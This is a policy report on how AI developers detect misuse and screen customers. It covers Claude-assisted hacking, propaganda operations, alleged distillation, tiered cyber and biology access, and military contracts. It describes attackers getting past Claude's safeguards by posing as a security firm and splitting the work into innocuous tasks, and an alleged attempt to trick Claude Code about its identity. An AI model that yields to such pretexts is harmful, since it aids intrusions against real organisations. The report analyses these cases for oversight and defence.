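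The attackers told Claude they worked for a cybersecurity firm and were testing defences, and they divided the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless on its own. Claude then looked for weaknesses in the targets' systems, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, while people stepped in at four to six decision points in each campaign. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

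Anthropic is the only source for these details. It did not name the victims or publish the technical traces that other security teams would need to check its account. A developer has some interest in making its model sound powerful, although this story was also embarrassing for Anthropic.

The attackers relied mainly on ordinary open-source hacking tools, so they could probably have attacked the same organisations without Claude, but using it saved them labour. If Claude did 80% of the work, the same staff could run five times as many attacks, and at 90%, ten times as many. The actual gain was smaller, because Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, and somebody had to check them.

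A month earlier, OpenAI had reached a similar view of its own models. It saw no evidence that attackers were using them to produce new offensive capabilities, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI releases disruption report for malicious uses of AI* (2025). Both assessments cover 2025 models. Newer models are much better at hacking and may now let some attackers do things they otherwise couldn't.

### Russian and Iranian propaganda

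On October 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned ChatGPT accounts behind two propaganda campaigns. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls the campaigns "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines". OpenAI rated their severity at 4 and 5 on a six-point scale. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026), OpenAI had never before reported an influence campaign that it considered high-impact.

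The Russian operators ran a sham research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Local employees, who apparently didn't know whom they worked for, wrote much of what the centre published. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators used ChatGPT for fake leaked documents and scripts for fake audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw official denials. But the operators seem to have used ChatGPT mostly for office work. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes them writing progress reports to unnamed superiors.

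Iranian operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran to real publications. OpenAI traced nearly 100 articles, published or republished in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. The operators used ChatGPT to polish the articles, draft the pitches to editors, and produce batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes or replies.

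OpenAI does not offer its service in Russia, and both groups connected through virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location. So OpenAI did not choose these customers, and any fees they paid were trivial. The commercial question in such cases is how much a company spends on finding people who lie about who they are.

OpenAI judged that the campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making parts of the work easier. The evidence mostly supports this. Planted articles reached more people than fake social media accounts did, and planting them depended on persuading editors and hiring staff, as it would have decades ago. ChatGPT probably mattered most to the Iranians, who wrote their prompts mainly in Persian and needed to sound like professional journalists in another language. They could have paid a translator, but posing as seven plausible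 reporters would then have cost much more.

Other campaigns have had less reach. The research firm Graphika found in *Cheap Tricks* that some AI-enabled operations depend on mass-produced, low-quality posts and get minimal engagement. AI made this propaganda cheaper, but the posts had little visible effect.

Bans rarely end an operation. In October 2024 OpenAI exposed a Russian campaign it called "Stop News", and a year later it had to ban the group again. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) records that the group made videos with other companies' AI tools. In August 2026 OpenAI banned another Russian group, which was promoting a supposed think tank in Israel (OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026)). Fortune (2026) noted that those users, too, had used VPNs to get around the block on Russia. When several developers sell similar models, operators banned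 by one of them lose some time and have to buy a new subscription.

### The distillation dispute

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger one. Researchers use it routinely, often on models they own. American developers' terms forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of other models. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the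 Chinese government's knowledge.

According to the agencies, the companies sent requests through cloud providers and through resellers whose systems hide the customer's details. They also allegedly used "transfer stations", a grey market of intermediaries that get around the American developers' regional restrictions, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. If one route closed, software switched to another. The most specific allegations concern individual companies. Moonshot allegedly trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. MiniMax allegedly used Claude Code for its own programming and tried to trick it into believing that it was a MiniMax product.

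China rejected the accusation within a day. A spokesperson for its Commerce Ministry called it groundless and without legal basis, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on the accusation. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) added that the agencies had provided no evidence. They also cited the ministry's claim that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The Foreign Ministry rejected the accusation too, and Stan (2026) quotes its wording in the title of *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

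The complaint about evidence is partly justified. The agencies list models and skills in detail but do not publish account records or samples of copied text. The dates in at least one list also conflict. The agencies say DeepSeek copied American models for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the models listed for that period include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek kept updating V3 after that, so the mismatch could be due to careless dating, but it is still a reason to treat the details as allegations.

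Most of the Chinese reply defends distillation in general, which the agencies accept as legitimate. That defence doesn't address whether the six companies broke their suppliers' terms, which depends on how they got access and what they did with the answers.

If the allegations are right, American models saved the six Chinese companies a good deal of time and money, though the companies could presumably have built their models without this help. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, which is hard to reconcile with the small amount of text allegedly copied unless that text was unusually valuable. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so 5 billion copied tokens would be about 1/3,000 of that amount. But examples of careful reasoning are useful late in training, when a developer needs far less text and would otherwise pay experts to write it.

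Distillation also reverses the usual commercial incentive. At $15 per million tokens, a developer receives only $75,000 for 5 billion tokens, which is very little for helping a competitor catch up. Developers therefore have a strong financial reason to look for distillation, but no comparable reason to look for surveillance by a paying government customer.

### Why threat reports give no rate of misuse

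OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all publish reports on how states and criminals misuse AI. These reports are the main source on prohibited misuse, but they can't show how common it is. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) described ten cases. The company reported on two groups of accounts in June 2026, one group in August and two operations in October. OpenAI chooses which cases to publish and does not disclose how many it left out or how many accounts it examined.

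A company's choice of which cases to publish can coincide with its interests. One of the two groups in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* posted comments and images claiming that AI data centres were raising families' electricity bills. OpenAI needs such data centres and benefits when people associate the complaint with Chinese propaganda. The accounts may have been what OpenAI described, and it had good reason to ban them, but readers can't tell whether the case was more serious than the ones OpenAI didn't write about.

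To estimate the rate of abuse from Anthropic's totals of banned accounts, one needs to know how many accounts there were and what share of the abusive ones the company caught. Suppose a developer has 100 million accounts and correctly bans a million of them. Then 2% of its accounts are abusive if it caught half of the abusive ones, and 20% are if it caught one in twenty.

The increase over time is just as ambiguous. Anthropic's total of banned accounts grew about 16.5 times between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Even with no rise in how often users misused Claude, the total would grow that much if the number of users tripled, the share of abusers caught doubled and new grounds for a ban multiplied the total by 2.75. Accounts are also an odd unit to count, because a company that copies a model through bulk subscriptions may use a great many, while an army may reach the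 model through a single integrator.

Each developer also sees only the part of a malicious operation that uses its own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that the people running these operations may use different companies' models at different stages and usually combine them with older tools, such as websites and social media accounts. Two developers could each count the same operation, or each see too little of it to become suspicious.

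A developer could estimate the rate of violations by having reviewers read a random sample of conversations. If they found 20 violations in 100,000 conversations, the rate would be about 0.02%, and sampling error would put the true figure between roughly 0.012% and 0.031%. This method would be useful for common abuses such as fraud, but it would almost certainly miss an espionage campaign that made up one conversation in ten million. The developer also couldn't sample conversations on a classified network that it can't see into.

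Reports of this kind also leave out uses that the developer's terms permit, even if those uses harm many people, because there is no violation to report.

### Claude in Venezuela and Iran

In February 2026 Axios reported that the Pentagon had used Claude in that year's American intervention in Venezuela. Public reporting has not established what Claude did there. It could have been used for tasks as different as summarising intercepted messages and helping choose bombing targets, so outsiders cannot judge whether it changed the outcome. The report added to the strain between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which were already arguing over how the military could use the model.

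More is known about Claude's use in the Iran campaign, which began on February 28, 2026. Claude ran on classified networks as part of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which brings together intelligence for military commanders. Accounts of its role in choosing targets come only from press reports. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that Claude was generating proposed targets in the campaign. The newsletter Natural20 relays a similar account from *The Wall Street Journal*, whose unnamed sources said Claude was used for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battle scenarios. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, declined to discuss specific systems.

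On the first day of the campaign, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the Iranian city of Minab. Amnesty counted more than 150 dead, including at least 120 children. Amnesty, Human Rights Watch and several news organisations concluded that the missile was probably an American-made Tomahawk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026). As of June 2026, the Pentagon was still investigating and had not publicly accepted responsibility. Amnesty International USA reported that a Senate committee had voted to limit Hegseth's travel funds until he released the findings. No public evidence shows that Claude, or any other AI tool, proposed the school as a target.

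Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei about the strike in an interview that June. He called it "a really terrible thing to happen" and said that Anthropic did not know exactly how the military had used its models. He added that such a use would not have crossed the company's red lines, which rule out fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. He described the principle as "a human makes the final decision" and thought the military had followed it in this case.

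The Next Web objected that Amodei could not know that anyone had obeyed the principle if he didn't know how the military had used Claude. That is true of this strike, but his wider claim is easier to defend because he can know which kinds of use Anthropic allows without knowing what happened in Minab. If Claude suggested a target and an officer approved it, the use was permitted, even if the suggestion was wrong and the officer barely looked at it. The rule depends on who makes the decision and sets no standard for how carefully they make it.

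Some critics see little difference between permitted and forbidden uses here. The New Republic's *Claude Is Guilt-Ridden About the War* accuses the military of using Claude to attack Iran with lethal autonomous weapons, a use Anthropic claimed to oppose. Current reporting does not support that accusation. It describes software that proposes and ranks targets for people to approve.

A more careful worry is that human approval becomes a formality when targets arrive too quickly. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, warned of decisions that amount to a "rubber stamp". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who created the Pentagon's original Maven project, shares some of the concern. He asked at a Stanford workshop, "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?"

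The Next Web reports that Central Command hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and reportedly 13,000 by April 6. The first day's rate, one target every 86 seconds, could still allow proper review, because many people can review targets at once and planners may have checked many of them before the war began. At ten minutes per target, 21 people working eight-hour shifts could review a thousand in a day. At an hour per target, it would take 125 people. To find out whether the review was careless, an investigator would need to know how long reviewers spent on each target and how often they rejected one.

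The United States could have bombed Iran without Claude. The software most likely made the bombing faster, since Maven is meant to shorten the time between finding a target and striking it. Defenders of military AI reasonably argue that better analysis also prevents mistakes. Both speed and accuracy affect how many civilians are killed. Suppose that analysts working without AI choose 4,000 targets and get 2% of them wrong, which makes 80 mistaken strikes. If AI halves the error rate to 1% but triples the number of targets to 12,000, there are 120 mistaken strikes. The military could then truthfully claim to be more accurate even though it was hitting more schools and homes by mistake.

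Nobody has published the error rates that would settle this for Iran. In September 2026 the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products and removed them from Maven. It could now check its records to see whether commanders proposed fewer targets or rejected fewer afterwards, although a replacement model would make the comparison less clear.

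## How developers screen customers and approve uses

On November 9, 2022, three weeks before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI stopped requiring companies to register the applications they built on its models. It would rely on automated and manual monitoring instead, according to the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025). Two weeks earlier, it had begun letting developers launch products without waiting for its approval.

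OpenAI used to try to judge each use in advance. It now lets most customers in first and looks for misuse afterwards, much as Anthropic does. Both companies still closely question customers who want help with hacking or biology. Anthropic has also become stricter about who owns its customers.

### Reviewing every application

OpenAI (2020) opened its API to a limited group in June 2020 and required every application to pass a "production review" before its public release. Reviewers asked who would use the application, how risky it was, how its maker planned to deal with misuse, and how open-ended it was. A tool that turns a shop's sales figures into a weekly summary can do little else, but a website that passes any request to the model can produce many kinds of text, including spam.

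OpenAI's review was fairly light. On its request form, it asked for a video of up to two minutes per feature, which had to show how the application handled at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input. It usually replied within two business days. *Structured access* (2022), a paper on how developers can control models kept on their own servers, describes how OpenAI sorted proposed uses. OpenAI treated extracting keywords from a passage as generally safe, forbade spam, and decided case by case on riskier uses such as writing social media posts.

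OpenAI's pre-launch reviews probably did the most good with careless developers. In *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, jkane asked how to prepare a request. A staff member replied that safety was the review's main purpose and that the company tried to tell rejected developers what to change. OpenAI also required safeguards such as rate limits, user verification or human review before launch. It doesn't appear to have published how many applications it rejected, so outsiders can't tell how much harm the reviews prevented.

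The reviews missed a good deal of misuse. In March 2022, while they were still running, OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* reported that the company had stopped hundreds of actors who were trying to misuse GPT-3. OpenAI had designed its rules mainly around propaganda and malware, but it also found spam for dubious medical products and people role-playing racist fantasies, which it hadn't expected or had expected to be less common. It had capped the length of the model's answers because it feared long misleading articles, but in a pilot study the cap made little difference to how often users broke the rules.

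A reviewer could judge only the product a developer described, which the developer could change afterwards. *Structured access* suggests that a provider could notice this by monitoring the prompts an application sends. But a provider that monitors prompts anyway gains less from approving the application beforehand. In the forum thread, another developer pointed out that people might get around OpenAI's limits on summarising text by uploading the text as a document and asking questions about it.

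The reviewing work also grew with the number of customers. OpenAI dropped its waiting list in November 2021 but kept the application reviews, as AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021) reported. If a review takes half an hour, one person can do 16 in a working day, so 10,000 new applications a day would need 625 reviewers. Any product that changed would need another review.

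OpenAI did not say in its changelog why it ended registration. It had said it ended the waiting list because it was increasingly confident that it could detect and respond to misuse, and it may have ended registration for the same reason. The change also removed a delay that cost it sales. For a short time before ending registration, OpenAI let developers launch as soon as they had submitted a form, provided they complied with its policies and attached an ID for each end user to their requests. With those IDs, OpenAI could presumably trace abuse to one person and avoid shutting down a whole application.

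### What a customer has to prove now

Banks call this kind of screening a know-your-customer (KYC) check, and it starts with verifying the customer's identity. Many customers of AI developers don't go through even this first step, because OpenAI and Anthropic ask for proof of identity only for certain products or when something prompts a check.

OpenAI introduced its "Verified Organisation" status in April 2025 for developers who wanted its most advanced models. At first, one person's government ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, as Singh reported in the Indian newspaper *Business Standard*. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now limits each person to verifying one account or organisation, which makes it harder for one willing employee to open dozens of accounts. Businesses may also have to give a registration or tax number, which OpenAI may compare with official records.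 Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a similar process, run by an outside company, Persona, in which customers show a physical ID and may have to take a live selfie.

These steps establish that a document is genuine and belongs to the person holding it, but not who is paying that person or why.

Ownership is harder to check than identity. Anthropic already refused to serve certain countries, including China, but Chinese companies kept getting access through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to any organisation controlled by owners in those countries, wherever it operates, including those more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. The change meant that a firm in Dublin or Singapore could lose access because of its owners. Semafor's *Anthropic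 blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called this the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China, which isn't quite right, since RTÉ noted that ChatGPT was also unavailable there.

Anthropic's ban covers control in general, with majority ownership as only one example, so it can apply even when a parent company's indirect stake is below 50%. If a Shenzhen company owns 60% of a Singapore holding company that owns 70% of a Dublin software firm, multiplying the stakes gives it 42% of the Dublin firm. The ban would still apply because the Shenzhen company controls the holding company, which controls the Dublin firm. However, a reviewer has to find the chain first, and company registers in many countries don't record who ultimately owns a business.

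Anthropic said it banned Chinese companies from using Claude because Chinese law can force them to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and because they could use Claude to build competing models. The ban costs Anthropic some sales but also hinders its rivals, so it is weak evidence that the company puts security ahead of revenue.

Sanctions lists name people and organisations that a country's businesses may not deal with. OpenAI's guide mentions "compliance or risk screening" and Anthropic's mentions legal obligations, but neither guide names the lists the company checks. Screening software typically compares names, so it can miss a new company with the same owners as a listed one.

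OpenAI may ask a business how it intends to use the technology, but it no longer approves most uses beforehand. One exception is national security and intelligence work, which its usage policy forbids "without our review and approval". An agency or contractor that wants to use ChatGPT for intelligence work therefore needs approval first, roughly as every developer using OpenAI's models did before 2022, but it can negotiate the terms.

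Microsoft also approves some uses in advance. In June 2022, it began requiring new customers for its facial recognition services to apply for access. Microsoft and Google resell Anthropic's models, but a customer who wants Claude with fewer restrictions on hacking must apply to Anthropic even if it buys through their clouds. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the customer runs a command that proves it administers the Google or Microsoft account, and Anthropic then decides on the application. On Google's Agent Platform, the customer must also agree to share data with Anthropic. Developers can't see who uses their models through a cloud company, and these applications help with that problem only for customers who ask for special access.

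Developers can also withdraw approval. According to OpenAI, individuals in its cybersecurity programme had until October 1, 2026 to register a physical security key, and those who later remove it lose access and have to verify their identity again. The company also withdrew access from some people after it found a technical error in its verification process, and asked them to reapply. The security key rules protect approved accounts from theft, but they don't verify that a customer is still doing the work it described. To check that, developers rely on what customers report and on the requests they send to the model. When an organisation repeatedly sends GPT-5 high-risk requests, OpenAI warns it and then, usually after seven days, cuts off its access to the model.

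### Why strict checks are limited to a few models

Malicious customers are rare, and even a good check wrongly flags some honest customers. With enough honest customers, the wrong flags outnumber the correct ones. The numbers below are invented.

If a developer has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are malicious, and its check catches 90% of malicious accounts and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, it will flag 90 malicious accounts and 9,999 honest ones. Fewer than one in a hundred of the flagged accounts is malicious. If a reviewer needs half an hour for each, reviewing them all takes about 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of one person's work.

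Suppose that 5,000 people apply for a model that is very good at hacking, and 50 of them are malicious. The same check flags 45 malicious applicants and about 50 honest ones, so nearly half of the flags are correct. One reviewer can review all the flags in about 47 hours. A larger share of the flags is correct than before, with the same check, because malicious people make up 1% of the applicants but only 0.01% of the accounts.

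The difference also affects whether it makes sense to turn away flagged customers without a review. Among all accounts, the developer would lose 111 honest customers for each malicious one it stopped, so this would be worthwhile only if an average malicious account did more than 111 times as much harm as losing an honest customer. That seems unlikely for ordinary spam. Among the applicants, the ratio is only 1.1, and one misuse could do far more harm, because the model could help someone break into a hospital or a power company.

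A developer could run a second check on the accounts that the first one flagged. If the second check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, 81 malicious accounts and about 100 honest ones would still be flagged. That is far more manageable, but the developer would now miss 19 of the 100 malicious accounts instead of 10. Automated monitoring followed by human review works roughly this way, which helps explain why OpenAI could replace its advance reviews with monitoring.

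The example is optimistic in treating every malicious applicant as equally easy to catch. Suppose that 10 of the 50 are teams working for a government, with a real office and a plausible history, and that the check catches only 30% of them. It would then catch 39 of the 50 and miss 11, including seven government teams, so most of those who got through would be the applicants with the most skill and money.

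Nobody outside the companies knows how many applicants they reject. Few malicious people may apply, because applying means handing over a passport. The screening programme would still have worked, since those people would have to use the restricted model, but the low number of rejections would make it look unnecessary.

### Access to models for hacking and biology

Tiered access means giving stronger or less restricted models only to customers who pass extra checks. Anthropic's best-known case began in April 2026, when Project Glasswing gave a small group of organisations the company's Claude Mythos Preview model. The aim was to let defenders find and fix software flaws before attackers had similar tools, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders*. In June, Anthropic added 150 organisations in power, healthcare, communications and other industries, bringing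 the total to about 200. It declined to name the new ones, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

By November 2026, Anthropic was selling the same underlying model in two forms. Anyone can buy Claude Fable 5.2, whose safeguards block or limit its answers on risky subjects. Claude Mythos 5.2 has fewer of those safeguards, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that access is limited to organisations and professionals the company has vetted for cybersecurity or the life sciences. By default, Anthropic also keeps Mythos customers' data for 30 days to check for misuse.

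OpenAI launched Daybreak, its equivalent for cybersecurity, in May 2026. The company added two tiers, Blue and Red, on August 10, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). The table compares the tiers as the two companies described them in late 2026.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Target of two days for a decision |
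| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks and tools for them | Up to 75 users; target of two weeks, with delays |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 users; the US government takes part in the review |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, checking fixes | Fewer refusals on some models, but not the newest |
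| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised testing and research on flaws | Separate approval for the specialised GPT-6 Cyber model |

Anthropic asks for evidence that it can check independently. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates and proof of work done in the past 12 months. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. The Chinese-sponsored hackers who misused Claude Code in 2025 told the model that they worked for a cybersecurity firm. Under these rules, they would have had to set up such a firm, or take over a real one, to get the less restricted model.

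Both companies also try to stop approved customers from sharing their access with others. OpenAI forbids Daybreak customers to resell their access or build it into products for others, though it has a separate partner programme for that. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service that a security firm offers its clients. The firm's own staff may use Claude and hand over a finished report, or clients may use a defensive product that doesn't let them direct the model. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products in which clients write their own prompts, because it would have to trust people it hadn't screened.

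Developers screen biology customers in much the same way. Organisations applying through OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describe their research, which must fit their institution's mission. They promise to report any material change, and to tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect misuse of their access. OpenAI can suspend them without a refund, and customers who break the terms may also have to cover the cost of claims against OpenAI. Anthropic at first kept biologists on its weaker Opus models while it worked with the US government on an access programme. Life scientists can now apply for Mythos 5.2.

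### KYC by cloud companies

Some researchers want cloud companies to check customers as well. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) were concerned that Chinese organisations could use the internet to rent advanced American chips that export controls stopped them from buying. American cloud companies had no duty to verify a customer's identity before giving it access. Egan and Heim proposed that the government require cloud companies to verify the identity of customers who use very large amounts of computing power, and to report high-risk ones.

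Renting out chips is easier to control than selling them because a cloud company can cut off access at any time, but nobody can recall a chip after export. The company also knows how many chip-hours each customer has used, since it charges for them. For example, a hypothetical customer that runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, performs about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Under some proposals, closer scrutiny would start at 10²⁵ operations, so the cloud company could identify this customer from its bill without reading its data.

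In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed four jobs for cloud companies: securing models against theft, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and cutting off those that break the rules. They compared this role to airlines checking passengers' identities and banks looking for laundered money. They thought cloud companies could probably tell whether a customer was training a model or running a finished one. But cloud companies can't confirm finer details, such as what data went into a model, without access to the customer's code and data.

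A customer could evade such a scheme by splitting its work among several cloud companies so that none sees the total, which is why Egan and Heim wanted the companies to work together. It could also move to a country with weaker rules. Some of the largest cloud companies develop AI themselves or have close ties to a developer, so Heim and colleagues wanted the rules to cover a company's own use of its chips too.

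These proposals do little about the harmful uses that most concern critics of AI companies' deals. Egan and Heim dealt with the development of powerful models and left their use aside. Heim and colleagues excluded services that offer access to a finished model. A police force that uses Claude through Amazon isn't training a model and would never use enough computing power to come near the threshold.

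In October 2023, President Biden ordered the US Commerce Department, in Executive Order 14110, to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those that trained very capable models. The department proposed a rule in January 2024 that would have required cloud companies to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details and IP addresses, and to make sure that their foreign resellers did the same.

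President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the department had finalized the rule, and the department appears not to have done so since. The revocation did not by itself prevent the department from finalizing the rule, which also rested on an earlier order about foreign cyberattacks. KYC for buyers of computing power was still a proposal in September 2025, when *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) included it among the steps governments should take.

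### Human rights due diligence

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks mostly protect the seller and its government from the customer, while human rights due diligence is a way to find out whom a sale might hurt. It comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The principles don't legally bind companies, though some countries have since passed laws based on them.

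The method has four steps. First, a company assesses how its own work and its business relationships harm or might harm people, and it consults the people affected. Second, it acts on what it finds. If it is causing the harm, it should stop. If it is only contributing, it should end its contribution and use its influence on the others involved. If its product only links it to harm a customer causes, it should press the customer to change and consider ending the relationship if that fails. Third, it tracks whether its action worked. Fourth, it reports publicly on what it did. When it can't address every harm at once, it starts with the most severe, judged by how grave they are, how many people they affect and whether they can be undone.

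A developer that sells a model to an integrator with police customers would first ask which forces use the product and talk to people whom the software might wrongly identify. It might then require the integrator to log each search and drop any force that refused logging. The developer would also have to check the logs, or pay someone to, because a contract doesn't show what officers do.

Google hired the consultancy BSR to assess a tool that recognised celebrities in photographs and video, and BSR published a summary in 2019. This due diligence led to a kind of customer screening, in which Google offered the tool only to approved customers, mainly in media and entertainment. Google also restricted the list of people the tool could recognise and let celebrities opt out. Google could list the likely uses of such a narrow tool, but no developer can do that for a model that writes, programs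 and analyses documents for anybody. OpenAI's early reviewers had the same difficulty, and this is a reason to start such assessments with particular customers rather than the whole model.

Microsoft's dealings with the Israeli military show the problem with screening a customer late. Microsoft reviewed those dealings twice in 2025, after complaints from employees and a newspaper investigation. By then, the military had been using its services for some time. In June 2026, Microsoft promised better checks before it signs national security contracts. Under the Guiding Principles, screening would have started at that stage.

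### Who gets through and who is shut out

Resellers are the most obvious way around these controls. The Chinese companies accused of distillation allegedly relied on them, and one allegation concerns Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released nine months after its ban on Chinese-owned customers. If the allegation is right, the ban did more to make access harder than to prevent it. Individuals have an easier option. RTÉ notes that some people in China use VPNs to reach ChatGPT and Claude.

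Front companies are harder to screen out because everything in the application may be true except the stated purpose. The firm exists, the director's passport is real and the testers have their certificates. Anthropic requires a registration at least a year old, which makes setting up a front company slower and more expensive and would deter most criminals. But an intelligence agency can wait a year or recruit somebody at an approved firm.

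Stricter rules also shut out honest customers. An engineer at a Chinese-owned firm in Dublin, for example, can't use Claude at work. OpenAI acknowledges in its description of the *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can hinder beneficial research, but it offers the programme only to select institutions that have service agreements with it. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Anthropic's cyber programme is closed to most customers of Amazon's Bedrock service because Bedrock doesn't yet let people review the requests that automated systems flag.

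Customers who fail a check may never learn why. OpenAI says that nobody can manually override a verification result and that it won't give further details of a decision. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a customer complained on OpenAI's forum that the company had accepted a genuine ID and then refused access without giving a reason or allowing a second attempt. This is one person's account, and the check may have found something the customer didn't mention. Saying little is also defensible, because a detailed explanation would teach a fraudster what to change. Anthropic is somewhat more forgiving. It has an appeal form for banned accounts and lets rejected applicants to its cyber programme try again after seven days.

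Screening is hardest on small organisations. A bank with a security department can supply an annual report and an ISO certificate within an hour, but a volunteer who maintains widely used free software may have neither. It helps that Anthropic and OpenAI both let individuals apply for their lowest tier. But if attackers can work faster with the same model, a defender who waits two months for approval is worse off than before the model existed.

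Private companies make nearly all of these decisions. One of OpenAI's criteria is an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which could favour a large security company over a small hospital. Anthropic reserves the right to withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Defenders of this arrangement can argue that the developer knows best what its model can do, and that the obvious alternatives are to release the model to everybody or to nobody. Government involvement adds some public authority but also brings in that government's interests. For example, a European grid operator that wants to test its own systems under Anthropic's highest tier depends partly on the US government.

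Access to the strongest model is valuable, so a developer also has some commercial reason to approve its biggest customers quickly. OpenAI states that a purchase alone doesn't guarantee access to Daybreak, which leaves open whether being a large customer helps. The companies could settle much of this without naming anyone, by publishing how many organisations applied, how many they refused and how long each waited, broken down by size and country.

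Even a perfect check on customers would not prevent harmful uses that are permitted. Nobody doubted the Pentagon's identity when it bought Claude, and it didn't need a front company or a false purpose. When a customer is who it claims to be and wants a lawful use that the developer objects to, the developer can refuse the sale or try to limit the use in the contract.

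## What a contract can forbid a customer to do

Suppose the Pentagon buys phone location records from a data broker and asks an AI model to list everyone who attended a protest. American agencies already buy such records, and government lawyers have generally held that the purchases require no warrant. Whether the model's developer can object depends on how its contract limits the customer.

A contract may prohibit mass domestic surveillance outright and let the developer interpret the ban, in which case the developer can object to a search even if it is legal. If the contract instead prohibits surveillance only as far as existing law does, the parties have to determine whether the search is legal, and the Pentagon's own lawyers will be the first to judge that. Under an any-lawful-use clause, the developer has no say over a legal search.

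A limit tied to existing law adds less than it seems to when a clause permits any lawful use, because that clause never permitted unlawful uses. The limit can still make it harder for the customer to change its position later, because the parties can name particular statutes, specify the versions in force on a certain date and record how they interpret them.

Explicit prohibitions also cause problems, because someone has to decide how many people must be watched before surveillance counts as "mass", or how brief an officer's review can be before a weapon counts as fully autonomous. If the developer decides, a private company is setting limits on an elected government's army. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, objects to this. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) quotes him as arguing that the military's rules can't be in the hands of one company.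 Some of the Pentagon's critics partly agree. Heidy Khlaaf, who has long criticised OpenAI's military work, finds it worrying that companies now make decisions about warfare that are "ultimately state obligations".

### The 2025 awards and the Hegseth memo

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's AI office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025). Each award had a ceiling of $200 million, so the Pentagon could spend up to $800 million in total but had not promised to spend that much.

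The Intercept sued for records of these agreements and obtained over 400 pages, many heavily redacted. According to its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, the companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting". All four also agreed to brief Pentagon officials on coming models, forecast the risks of those models and take part in simulated crises. In return, they could receive test data and briefings on military missions. A developer with such an agreement knows much more about its customer than one that sells access through a cloud company, but being briefed on a mission doesn't give the developer a right to refuse it.

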